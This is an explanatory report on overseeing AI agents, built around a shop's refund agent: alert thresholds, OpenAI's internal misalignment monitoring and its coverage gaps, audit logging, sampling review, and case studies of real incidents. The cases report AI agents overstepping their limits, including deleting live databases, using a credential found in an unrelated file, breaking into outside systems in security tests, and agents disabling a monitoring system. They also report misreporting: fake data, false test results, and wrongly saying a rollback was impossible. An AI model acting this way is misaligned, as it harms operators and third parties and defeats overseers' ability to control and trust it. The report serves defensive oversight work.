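A half-hour pause delays about 210 requests. If each delay costs the shop one dollar in enquiries and lost goodwill, *F* is 210 dollars. The repeating fault from the stop calculations costs 15,000 dollars in half an hour even with the rate limit, so a pause pays off if the alert has more than a 1.4 percent chance of being real. If the fault is only that the agent approves every claim, half an hour costs about 2,100 dollars, and the chance must be above about 9 percent for a pause to pay off.

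The shop should therefore set a higher limit for pausing than for alerting. At three standard deviations, the approval measure alone would raise about 142 false alerts a year. If the fault occurs once a year, fewer than 1 percent of alerts are real, which is too few to justify a pause. At four standard deviations, there are about three false alerts a year, so roughly one alert in four is real. The fault in which the agent approves every claim has a *z* of 4.2 and would still trigger the pause. Real data usually contain more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts, so the shop should test both limits on its past records before relying on them.

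False pauses can also make oversight less safe, because a "continue" button is another approval prompt, and people who have seen dozens of false alarms will probably press it without looking. In OpenAI's system for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which matters for safety as well as convenience.

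### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's accounts of its internal monitoring are among the most detailed any operator has published. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a system to monitor long-running models.

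OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July 2026 account.

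This is encouraging but modest evidence. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the test shows little about how they would handle new kinds of misbehaviour. The model also doesn't always attempt the same action in a rerun. If the monitor misses something, OpenAI may miss it too.

The severity ratings are open to question too. In one of the misses, the model's programs had frozen, and it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out, so it did no damage. If a shop's agent tried to end the payment software halfway through a batch of refunds, the shop should rate the attempt by the damage it could have done.

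By October, OpenAI had a system with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated detection followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text.
2. A reviewer based on a language model.
3. An investigative agent.
4. An automated investigation.

The base-rate problem explains why a company would want so many layers. Suppose one action in a million is a serious breach, and three successive checks each catch 90 percent of breaches and dismiss 99 percent of harmless actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmless action in a million gets through all three to trigger an alert, and about 42 percent of the alerts that reach a person are real. But the three checks together catch only 73 percent of breaches. These figures are illustrative and do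 not come from OpenAI.

An organisation that rents its model usually can't install activation probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. It can still follow the same order of stages, with a light check on everything and a more demanding one on the few cases that remain.

OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. The methods complement each other. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only problems that somebody has already detected. With simulated attacks, OpenAI knows what the system should catch and can measure how often it does, though the simulations may not match the attacks that matter in practice. Audits of ordinary traffic can find errors that no detector flagged.

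OpenAI also considers it a separate problem to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. If a developer trains a model until it triggers no alerts, the model may have learned to avoid alerts while still making mistakes. The shop faces a mild version of this problem whenever it rewrites the agent's instructions until the alerts stop. It should then check the agent against known errors that it didn't use when rewriting the instructions.

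OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, found through monitoring and other checks. OpenAI selected these cases for publication, so they don't show how often its agents misbehave.

### Coverage and its limits

A detector can only catch abnormal behaviour in the activity it receives. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports estimates by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity was eligible for monitoring in summer 2026. The share was 99.2 percent for Codex, the company's programming agent. It was roughly 75 to 94 percent for agents that used OpenAI's more powerful models through its general programming interface, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

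The share of all misbehaviour that a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its catch rate. If a monitor caught 90 percent of the misbehaviour in the activity it covered, and misbehaviour were equally common everywhere, it would catch 89 percent of the total at 99.2 percent coverage but only 68 percent at 75 percent coverage. The shop can make the same calculation for its agent's five tools. A monitor that checks every refund but none of the emails will miss cases where the agent promises customers money by email and never pays it.

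*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. According to Cross, OpenAI says it has patched all vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

The monitor also needs protection. Rao (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents had disabled the company's internal system for monitoring misbehavior. The refund agent should have no credential that lets it change its detectors, and a separate program should raise an alert if the detectors stop reporting. Otherwise a day without alerts could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the detectors weren't working.

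*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, says that AI systems may also become harder to monitor. For the refund agent, this is a reason to prefer detectors that use the shop's own records of orders, deliveries and payments, which stay readable even if the model's reasoning does not.

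## What should be logged, and how much of it reviewed?

People also need the shop's records later, when a customer disputes a decision or an auditor asks who allowed a payment. An audit log should contain enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a single refund, and the agent shouldn't be the only one writing it. The smaller the error rate people want to notice, the more logged decisions they need to recheck. The refund agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, so a random check of 300 will usually contain no errors.

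### The entry for one refund

Suppose an employee has approved the 900-dollar camera refund. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213; 4 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Agent and version | Refund agent 1; model of 2 November; instructions, version 17; tool definitions, version 9 |
| Acting for | The shop's customer service department |
| Instruction | Claim 7719: "The lens arrived cracked" |
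| Data read | Order 55120; courier's delivery record; returns policy, version 6; customer's photograph |
| Tool call and parameters | Issue refund: order 55120, 900 dollars, original card |
| Permission used | Refund credential 12: original card only, up to the price of the order |
| Approver | Employee 31 at 14:06:58, for 900 dollars to the original card |
| Result | Payment company accepted the refund, reference 88-4102 |
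| Hash of previous entry | 7b40…c9 |

The agent needs several version numbers because its parts change separately. The shop may rewrite the instructions in the same week that the supplier replaces the model, and if errors follow, somebody has to find out what changed just before they began. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would also record the version of controls such as the approval gate, which the model's documentation doesn't cover.

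Parameters, the details that determine an action's effect, are easy to leave out of a log. A July 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), the body that develops the internet's technical standards, lists seven things an agent's audit log must contain at a minimum, including the agent's identity, whom it acts for, the tool, the action requested and whether the system permitted it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list omits parameters. A log with only the minimum fields would show that the agent had permission to use the refund tool, but not whether it paid 50 dollars or 900. The draft includes one useful field missing from the table, the risk assessment that influenced the decision. If the shop logged its detector's score, it could check later how often high scores were right.

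The shop should log one decision for every claim it receives, including those the agent refuses. The agent makes no payment when it refuses a claim, so a log of payments would omit the roughly 2,000 claims it refuses every day.

The approver's entry should come from the approval system, not from the agent. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address, and the agent's chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's account. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. Under the IETF draft, too, an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. The approval also has to name the amount and the card,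 or an approval for 90 dollars might later appear to cover 900. Even with these details, the log can't establish whether the employee looked at the photograph before she clicked.

### Why the agent needs a second witness

In most products, the harness around the model both runs the tools and writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. The study then ran programming agents in a sandbox that separately recorded what passed between the harness and the model. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used agent, the agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had made, although nobody had tampered with them. When the model sent several calls at once, for example, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled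 a reader, who could not have told from a record alone whether it was one of them.

Reading records more carefully doesn't help much in spotting alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. The best of three AI models flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. On a different set of runs, a mechanical comparison with the outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

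A business will rarely have an independent record as complete as a researcher's sandbox, but the shop has several partial ones. The payment company records every refund, the mail service records every email, and the website records every claim that comes in. Once a day, a program can compare each of these with the agent's log and look for entries missing from either. If a refund is missing from the log, somebody or something used the credential in a way that wasn't logged. If the log shows a refund that the payment company didn't record, a customer may still be waiting for her money. Comparing the claims received with the decisions logged also covers refusals, which the payment company doesn't record.

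The comparison also determines what the shop can truthfully claim. A single unapproved payment disproves the claim that an employee approves every refund above 200 dollars. To support the claim, the shop needs an independent record that would show any violation. If the shop has lost the approval system's log for an afternoon, Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable for that afternoon and report the lost log as a separate fault.

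### What chained entries can prove

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing a single digit in the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each log entry contains the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, contents of entry *n*),

where *H* is a standard hash function. Suppose a dishonest employee changes 900 dollars to 90 in entry 48213. The entry's hash changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 48214, and any program that recomputes the chain will find the break. To hide the change, she would have to recompute every later entry as well.

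Someone with full control of the log can do that, so the shop has to keep a recent hash where she can't reach it. If a program sends the latest hash to the shop's accountant every hour, she can't rewrite anything older than an hour without leaving a mismatch. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log kept inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. It proposes storing the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly, though it says timestamping services and other append-only logs may also work. For refund disputes, sending hashes to the accountant is probably enough.

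A hash chain protects log entries from later changes but doesn't make them true or complete. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness omit or invent text as it wrote entries, and the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A small shop that can afford only one protection should therefore compare its log with the payment company's records before paying for hash chains.

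### Identifying an agent across companies

The shop logs the agent by name, but the payment company may see only a credential. If the refund agent starts a helper or exchanges messages with the courier's agent, each company uses its own label in its log, so nobody can connect the entries.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's significant outputs, such as purchases. The identifier could come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. They also proposed that both the company that runs the agent and the services it uses keep activity logs, which would give an investigator two accounts to compare. They presented these measures as options and didn't call for immediate adoption, largely because detailed information about someone's agent can amount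 to information about that person.

A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explained why existing identifiers fall short. Each access token belongs to one service, so it can't link an agent's actions at two companies, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. They proposed an ID for each running copy of an agent, and "identity binding", which ties the agent to a verified person or company as a registry ties a licence plate to a car's owner. The ID could also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can access. They acknowledge that attackers could use leaked IDs to pick targets, and that certificates may create false trust. Research on a privacy seal for websites found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

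Standards bodies took up the subject in 2026 but have not finished their work. NIST's February concept paper, which also included questions about auditing agents, drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The IETF draft with the seven audit fields, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), mostly applies existing internet standards to agents. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September, which is still a work in progress and is not binding.

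Two further standards concern logs. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft EN 18229-1 refers to it and is meant to support the logging duties in the EU AI Act. Its topics include how to choose the events worth logging and which events the deployer should monitor, according to VDE, the German electrotechnical association. Neither standard was final in June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), and both were still awaiting approval in September. The shop can't yet ask a supplier to certify its logs against either standard, but it can put the fields in the table above into the contract.

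Identifiers also work only if people use them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent that has no identifier by planting distinctive words or ideas in an exchange with it. The vendor of the agent's model can then search for them and find the account. This would help a shop under attack from a stranger's agent, if the vendor cooperates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for agents as less mature in detecting and remedying harm than in other respects.

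### Customers' data in the log

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the shop needs another way to delete a customer's data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a fingerprint of the sensitive content, and the log stores the content itself in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, a program clears the content and adds an entry recording that it did so, which leaves the chain intact. The shop can still prove that it refunded 900 dollars on 4 December, but can no longer read the customer's message. A plain fingerprint of a phone number isn't safe, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches. The shop should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the content.

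Access tokens should never enter the log, because anyone who finds a working token there can use it. The IETF draft recommends logging an identifier or hash of the token instead.

The shop can set different retention periods for different fields. It might keep messages and photographs until refund disputes have become rare, and the bare decisions for longer, as far as the law allows. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that long retention can reveal harms that appear slowly and only across many cases. If the agent refused customers from one district more often than others, no single entry would show it. They also suggest limiting what each person can see, with statistics for some purposes, records without names for others, and identifiable records only for those who can justify the need. An employee who rechecks refunds needs the photograph and the delivery record, but seldom the customer's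 name.

### Does the written reasoning match the decision?

The table has no field for the agent's reasons. The Japanese ministries warn that a model's stated grounds are only plausible ones, and considerable experimental evidence supports this. Researchers usually add a misleading hint to a question and compare the answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. Similarly, a refund agent might approve a late return because the customer said she was a journalist, then cite the returns policy as the reason.

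*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But models need it less and less. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Refund claims are a different kind of task, but a person can check one in a minute, so a current model can probably decide it without writing anything down. The reasons a model gives for ordinary refunds may therefore be among the least dependable.

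The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

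The shop may not receive the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some Anthropic models omitted their reasoning by default.

If the agent's reasoning is available, it is worth logging because it can suggest what a reviewer should check. Rerunning the case with one detail changed is a better way to find out what drove a decision. For example, if the agent approves the late return in 18 of 20 runs with the remark about journalism and in 4 of 20 without it, the remark clearly mattered, whatever the reasoning contains. This test requires a log of the exact inputs and versions, and the supplier must still offer the old model.

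### How many decisions to check

A log of 10,000 decisions a day is useful for settling disputes even if nobody reads it, but it won't reveal mistakes that no customer reports. Sampling review can, if the sample is large enough. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random decisions are all right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for *n* gives

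*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate).

With 1 error in 1,000, a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one error requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 decisions. Smaller samples often miss errors this rare, but they are good at revealing a serious deterioration:

| Random decisions checked | Chance of including an error at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
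| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of decisions. If the shop samples from one day's 10,000 decisions, exactly 10 of which are wrong, each correct decision it sets aside raises the chance that the next one is wrong, so about 2,600 checks are enough. At 2 dollars each, they would cost 5,200 dollars, while that day's errors cost 500 dollars.

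Spreading the work out makes more sense. If the shop checks 100 random decisions a day, it pays 200 dollars a day and reaches 3,000 decisions in a month. This assumes that the error rate stays about the same all month. When the supplier replaces the model, the shop has to start counting again.

Reviewers also miss errors, and the formula doesn't account for this. If an employee catches 80 percent of the errors in her sample, the shop has to multiply the error rate in the formula by 0.8, which increases the sample from 3,000 to about 3,750. If she catches 40 percent, close to the share of hidden defects that programmers found, the sample grows to about 7,500.

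### What a clean sample proves

By the rule of three, if *n* random checks reveal no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. So if an employee checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds nothing wrong, the agent could still be getting as many as about 1 in 100 wrong.

The rule follows from the same formula. The highest rate compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time, so (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*.

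If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 percent, the same as for the 300 large refunds in the threshold calculation. An error rate of 1 percent across all decisions would mean 100 mistakes a day, costing 5,000 dollars. That is ten times as many mistakes as the shop believes occur. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of errors, the limit rises to 2.5 percent.

Finding a few errors also leaves a lot of doubt about the true rate. If 3,000 checks turn up three errors, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 3 in 1,000. The shop therefore shouldn't conclude that its error rate has fallen just because the count drops from three one month to one the next.

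### Which decisions to draw

A purely random sample treats every decision alike, which is fair but inefficient. With 300 checks a day, the shop finds an error about once every three days.

It can find more errors by concentrating on the decisions where they are more likely. Suppose 1,000 of the day's decisions have a warning sign, such as a new customer or a missing delivery record, and 6 of the 10 wrong decisions are among them. If the employee checks 250 of those and 50 of the other 9,000, she will find about 1.5 errors a day, five times as many as with a random sample of the same size.

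If the shop finds 1.5 errors in 300 checks, its error rate appears to be 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 0.1 percent. To correct this, it has to give more weight to errors that were less likely to be checked. The employee checks a quarter of the suspicious decisions, so each error she finds among them counts as 4. She checks only 1 in 180 of the rest, so each error she finds there counts as 180, and a single one would sharply raise that day's estimate.

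Reviewing every one of the largest cases guards against the most expensive single mistakes. The approval gate already does this for payments, but not for refusals. If large claims are as common among refusals as among payments, the agent refuses about 75 claims a day that are above 200 dollars, and the shop could recheck them all for 150 dollars a day. Some of those customers would then get money they are owed without having to complain.

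Neither checking claims with warning signs nor reviewing all large claims can replace the random part of the sample. Warning signs come from errors that people already know about. If the agent began to misread one lamp supplier's invoices on small claims, and nobody considered lamps risky, a sample chosen by warning signs would include few of them, and the review of large claims would include none. Random selection is also hard to evade, whereas a fraudster who learns what triggers a check can avoid it. A program that the agent can't read should make the random selection after the agent has made its decision.

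A reasonable daily plan for the shop would be to review 100 random decisions, the 75 large refusals and 25 decisions with warning signs. This would cost 400 dollars a day, nearly as much as the agent's known mistakes cost. The expense is worthwhile only because the shop can't be sure that its figure of 1 in 1,000 is right or will stay right.

### Acceptance sampling and the agent's permissions

Factories have worked this way for decades, using acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects a few items from each delivery, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the main international standard for this method, ISO 2859-1, back to an American military standard, MIL-STD 105. The latest edition of ISO 2859-1 appeared in January 2026. According to the abstract published by Standards Australia (2026), it also applies to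 data, records and administrative procedures, so it seems to cover refund decisions.

The standard starts from an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defects that the buyer will tolerate. ISO explains that under the standard's switching rules, a buyer may inspect less when quality is good and stable, and should inspect more strictly, or stop relying on samples, when defects increase. According to BSI (2026), the new edition adds a formal procedure for skipping the inspection of some lots once the producer has met certain conditions.

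The switching rules apply to agents better than the accept-or-reject decision does, because the shop can't send back yesterday's 8,000 payments the way a factory can send back a bad lot. Rejection is also supposed to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer. That pressure doesn't work on a language model, though it might work on the model's supplier if the contract tied fees to the error rate.

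The shop could use review results to change the agent's permissions as well as the amount of checking. For example, whenever a week's random sample of 700 decisions contains three or more errors, it could halve the approval threshold and the hourly cap until someone finds the cause. At the usual error rate of 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger these cuts in about 3 percent of weeks, or less than twice a year. If the rate rose to 1 percent, the first week's sample would trigger the cuts 97 percent of the time.

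Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the agent started making 20 mistakes a day instead of 10, the rule would have a 17 percent chance of triggering each week, so detection would take about six weeks on average. That is slow, but the statistical detector that monitors total payments would need 144 days to detect the same change.

The number of errors shouldn't be the only trigger for tighter controls. Three refunds that went wrong because the agent misread the same courier's dates are more worrying than three unrelated slips, since the same fault has probably affected many refunds outside the sample. A payment to a card that the agent should never have been able to use calls for tighter controls at once, even if it is the only error that year.

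Loosening the controls should require more evidence than tightening them, because a run of clean results may be luck. Suppose the shop wants to raise its approval threshold from 200 to 400 dollars. By the escalation formula, reviewing a 400-dollar refund stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.625 percent of such refunds are wrong. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors would find them in 0.5 percent of refunds. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.625 percent, the shop needs her to review ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), or about 600, refunds between 200 and 400 dollars and find no errors. If she finds one, the shop needs about 950 refunds in total.

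The approval gate supplies these cases without extra work, and at 150 a day it would take four days to collect 600. The shop should wait longer, because four days won't include a seasonal rush and the reviewer's catch rate at the gate may be lower than 80 percent. Once the new limit takes effect, fraudsters may start claiming 399 dollars, so refunds between 200 and 400 dollars should make up a larger share of the sample for a while.

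### Where sampling fails

Sampling works for errors that are frequent and each cost little. If the agent misreads one courier's dates and gets 1 percent of all decisions wrong, 100 random checks a day will probably reveal it within three days. By then the shop has lost up to 15,000 dollars, which it can survive, and correcting the fault stops the daily losses.

Daily sampling is unlikely to catch a disaster that happens once in a million decisions. At 10,000 decisions a day, the shop can expect one every 100 days. A daily sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including that decision, and the employee would read it only after the harm was done. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an event at least once, the shop would have to check every decision for 300 days, or 3 million decisions, at a cost of 6 million dollars.

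A clean history is also weak evidence about such events. By the rule of three, a year without a disaster among 3.65 million decisions shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1.2 million, or about three a year. The shop needs blocks, narrow permissions and caps for these cases, and it can test them directly. For example, it can have a test copy of the agent try to pay 5,000 dollars to a stranger's card. This takes a minute, and if the payment goes through, the shop learns more than it would from a year of sampling.

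## Which controls failed in real incidents?

In most of the well-documented incidents, an agent could reach a live system that its task didn't require. Several of the organisations had approval rules, but the agent's access let it act without approval. Stopping the agent could have limited the harm in some cases, but in others the damage was complete within seconds.

### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a platform on which people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing it and posting about his progress. The agent could change both his program and its live database. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as meant to prevent any change to live systems.

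The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin found the loss himself, and when he questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, the agent had also produced fake data and false test results.

Lemkin had nothing left to stop, so he needed to recover his data. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes. The agent's answer delayed a recovery that would have worked from the start. A company should check whether an action can be undone in the system that holds the data. If the online shop's refund agent reports that it can't cancel a payment, an employee should still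 ask the payment company.

The freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent's write access in place. Revoking the agent's database credential would have enforced the freeze even if the agent ignored every instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among the company's fixes. A separate development database would have limited the damage from the same mistake to a test copy.

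### Two accounts of the Amazon outage

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times made the outage public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a customer-facing system, that the agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

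Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes before they go live, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. But Kiro had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than intended.

Amazon rejects the newspaper's account and attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, so its own staff presumably noticed it. The company calls the interruption brief but gives no duration.

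The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It was more specific in remarks to The Decoder, saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". This leaves open whether something went wrong internally.

Both sides agree that access controls failed, letting the agent act with permissions the engineer shouldn't have had. Amazon is right that any tool could have misused that access. But an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted a working environment to change it, and Amazon doesn't address the agent's decision to do so.

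Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Reviewers approve access rather than each action, so they see far fewer requests and have more reason to read them. The incident is also relevant to the shop's refund agent. If the agent ran under an employee's login, it would inherit her right to approve refunds above 200 dollars and could approve those refunds itself, bypassing the shop's approval gate.

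### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), Cursor, a widely marketed coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The project's settings included explicit safety rules.

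*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

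Crane noticed quickly and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database.

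PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the credential's permissions could have been narrower. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete storage. He argues that every such token at Railway has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment. He concedes that Railway's procedure for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion from reaching the live database.

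Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to ACS, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That distinction matters little for oversight, because an agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can read. The shop may have restricted its refund agent's payment credential to the original card, but an old, unrestricted key in a settings file would undo that. Somebody should search every file the agent can open for credentials before it starts work.

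The agent also took the less protected of two routes for deleting a volume. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours and let the customer undo the deletion, but it carried out the same command at once if a program sent it directly. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the backups, and it plans to make the scope of each token clearer.

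Crane would also require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That might not have saved his database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if the agent had told a busy reviewer the same thing, the reviewer could easily have approved the deletion. The delay would have worked even then, since Crane discovered the loss in ten minutes.

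Railway's backups survived. Crane criticised Railway for storing them in the same volume as the data, but Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps copies at another site. The deletion command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. PocketOS lost a working weekend largely because nobody could confirm that a good copy existed. A practice restoration might have revealed this problem before the incident.

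### Anthropic's open test environment

The four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the AI security company Irregular. In these security tests, Anthropic asked its models to attack another machine in a fictional network and find a piece of secret information on it. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the instructions set no limits on where it could look. In fact, a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

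Anthropic reports that four Claude models got into real outside systems across seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, reached several hundred rows of the company's live data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into third parties' systems, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after finding no way to abort its task.

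Nobody noticed the incidents while the agents were running. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three cases the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything. It did not find the fourth case, from January, until August.

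Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which had reached real systems. A reviewer sampling at random would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic instead searched for signs of internet access, which worked much better but could only find incidents in the records it searched, and the first review left out the transcripts that contained the January case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

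Two controls were missing: a tested isolation boundary and live monitoring of the runs. Anthropic names both, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test would probably have revealed it.

At least one outside control worked. The public repository where Mythos 5 had uploaded its software automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, and many more might have done so by the next day if it had stayed up.

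The models' own restraint was less dependable. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate was roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If runs are independent, a 30 percent rate gives a 97 percent chance of at least one harmful action in ten runs.

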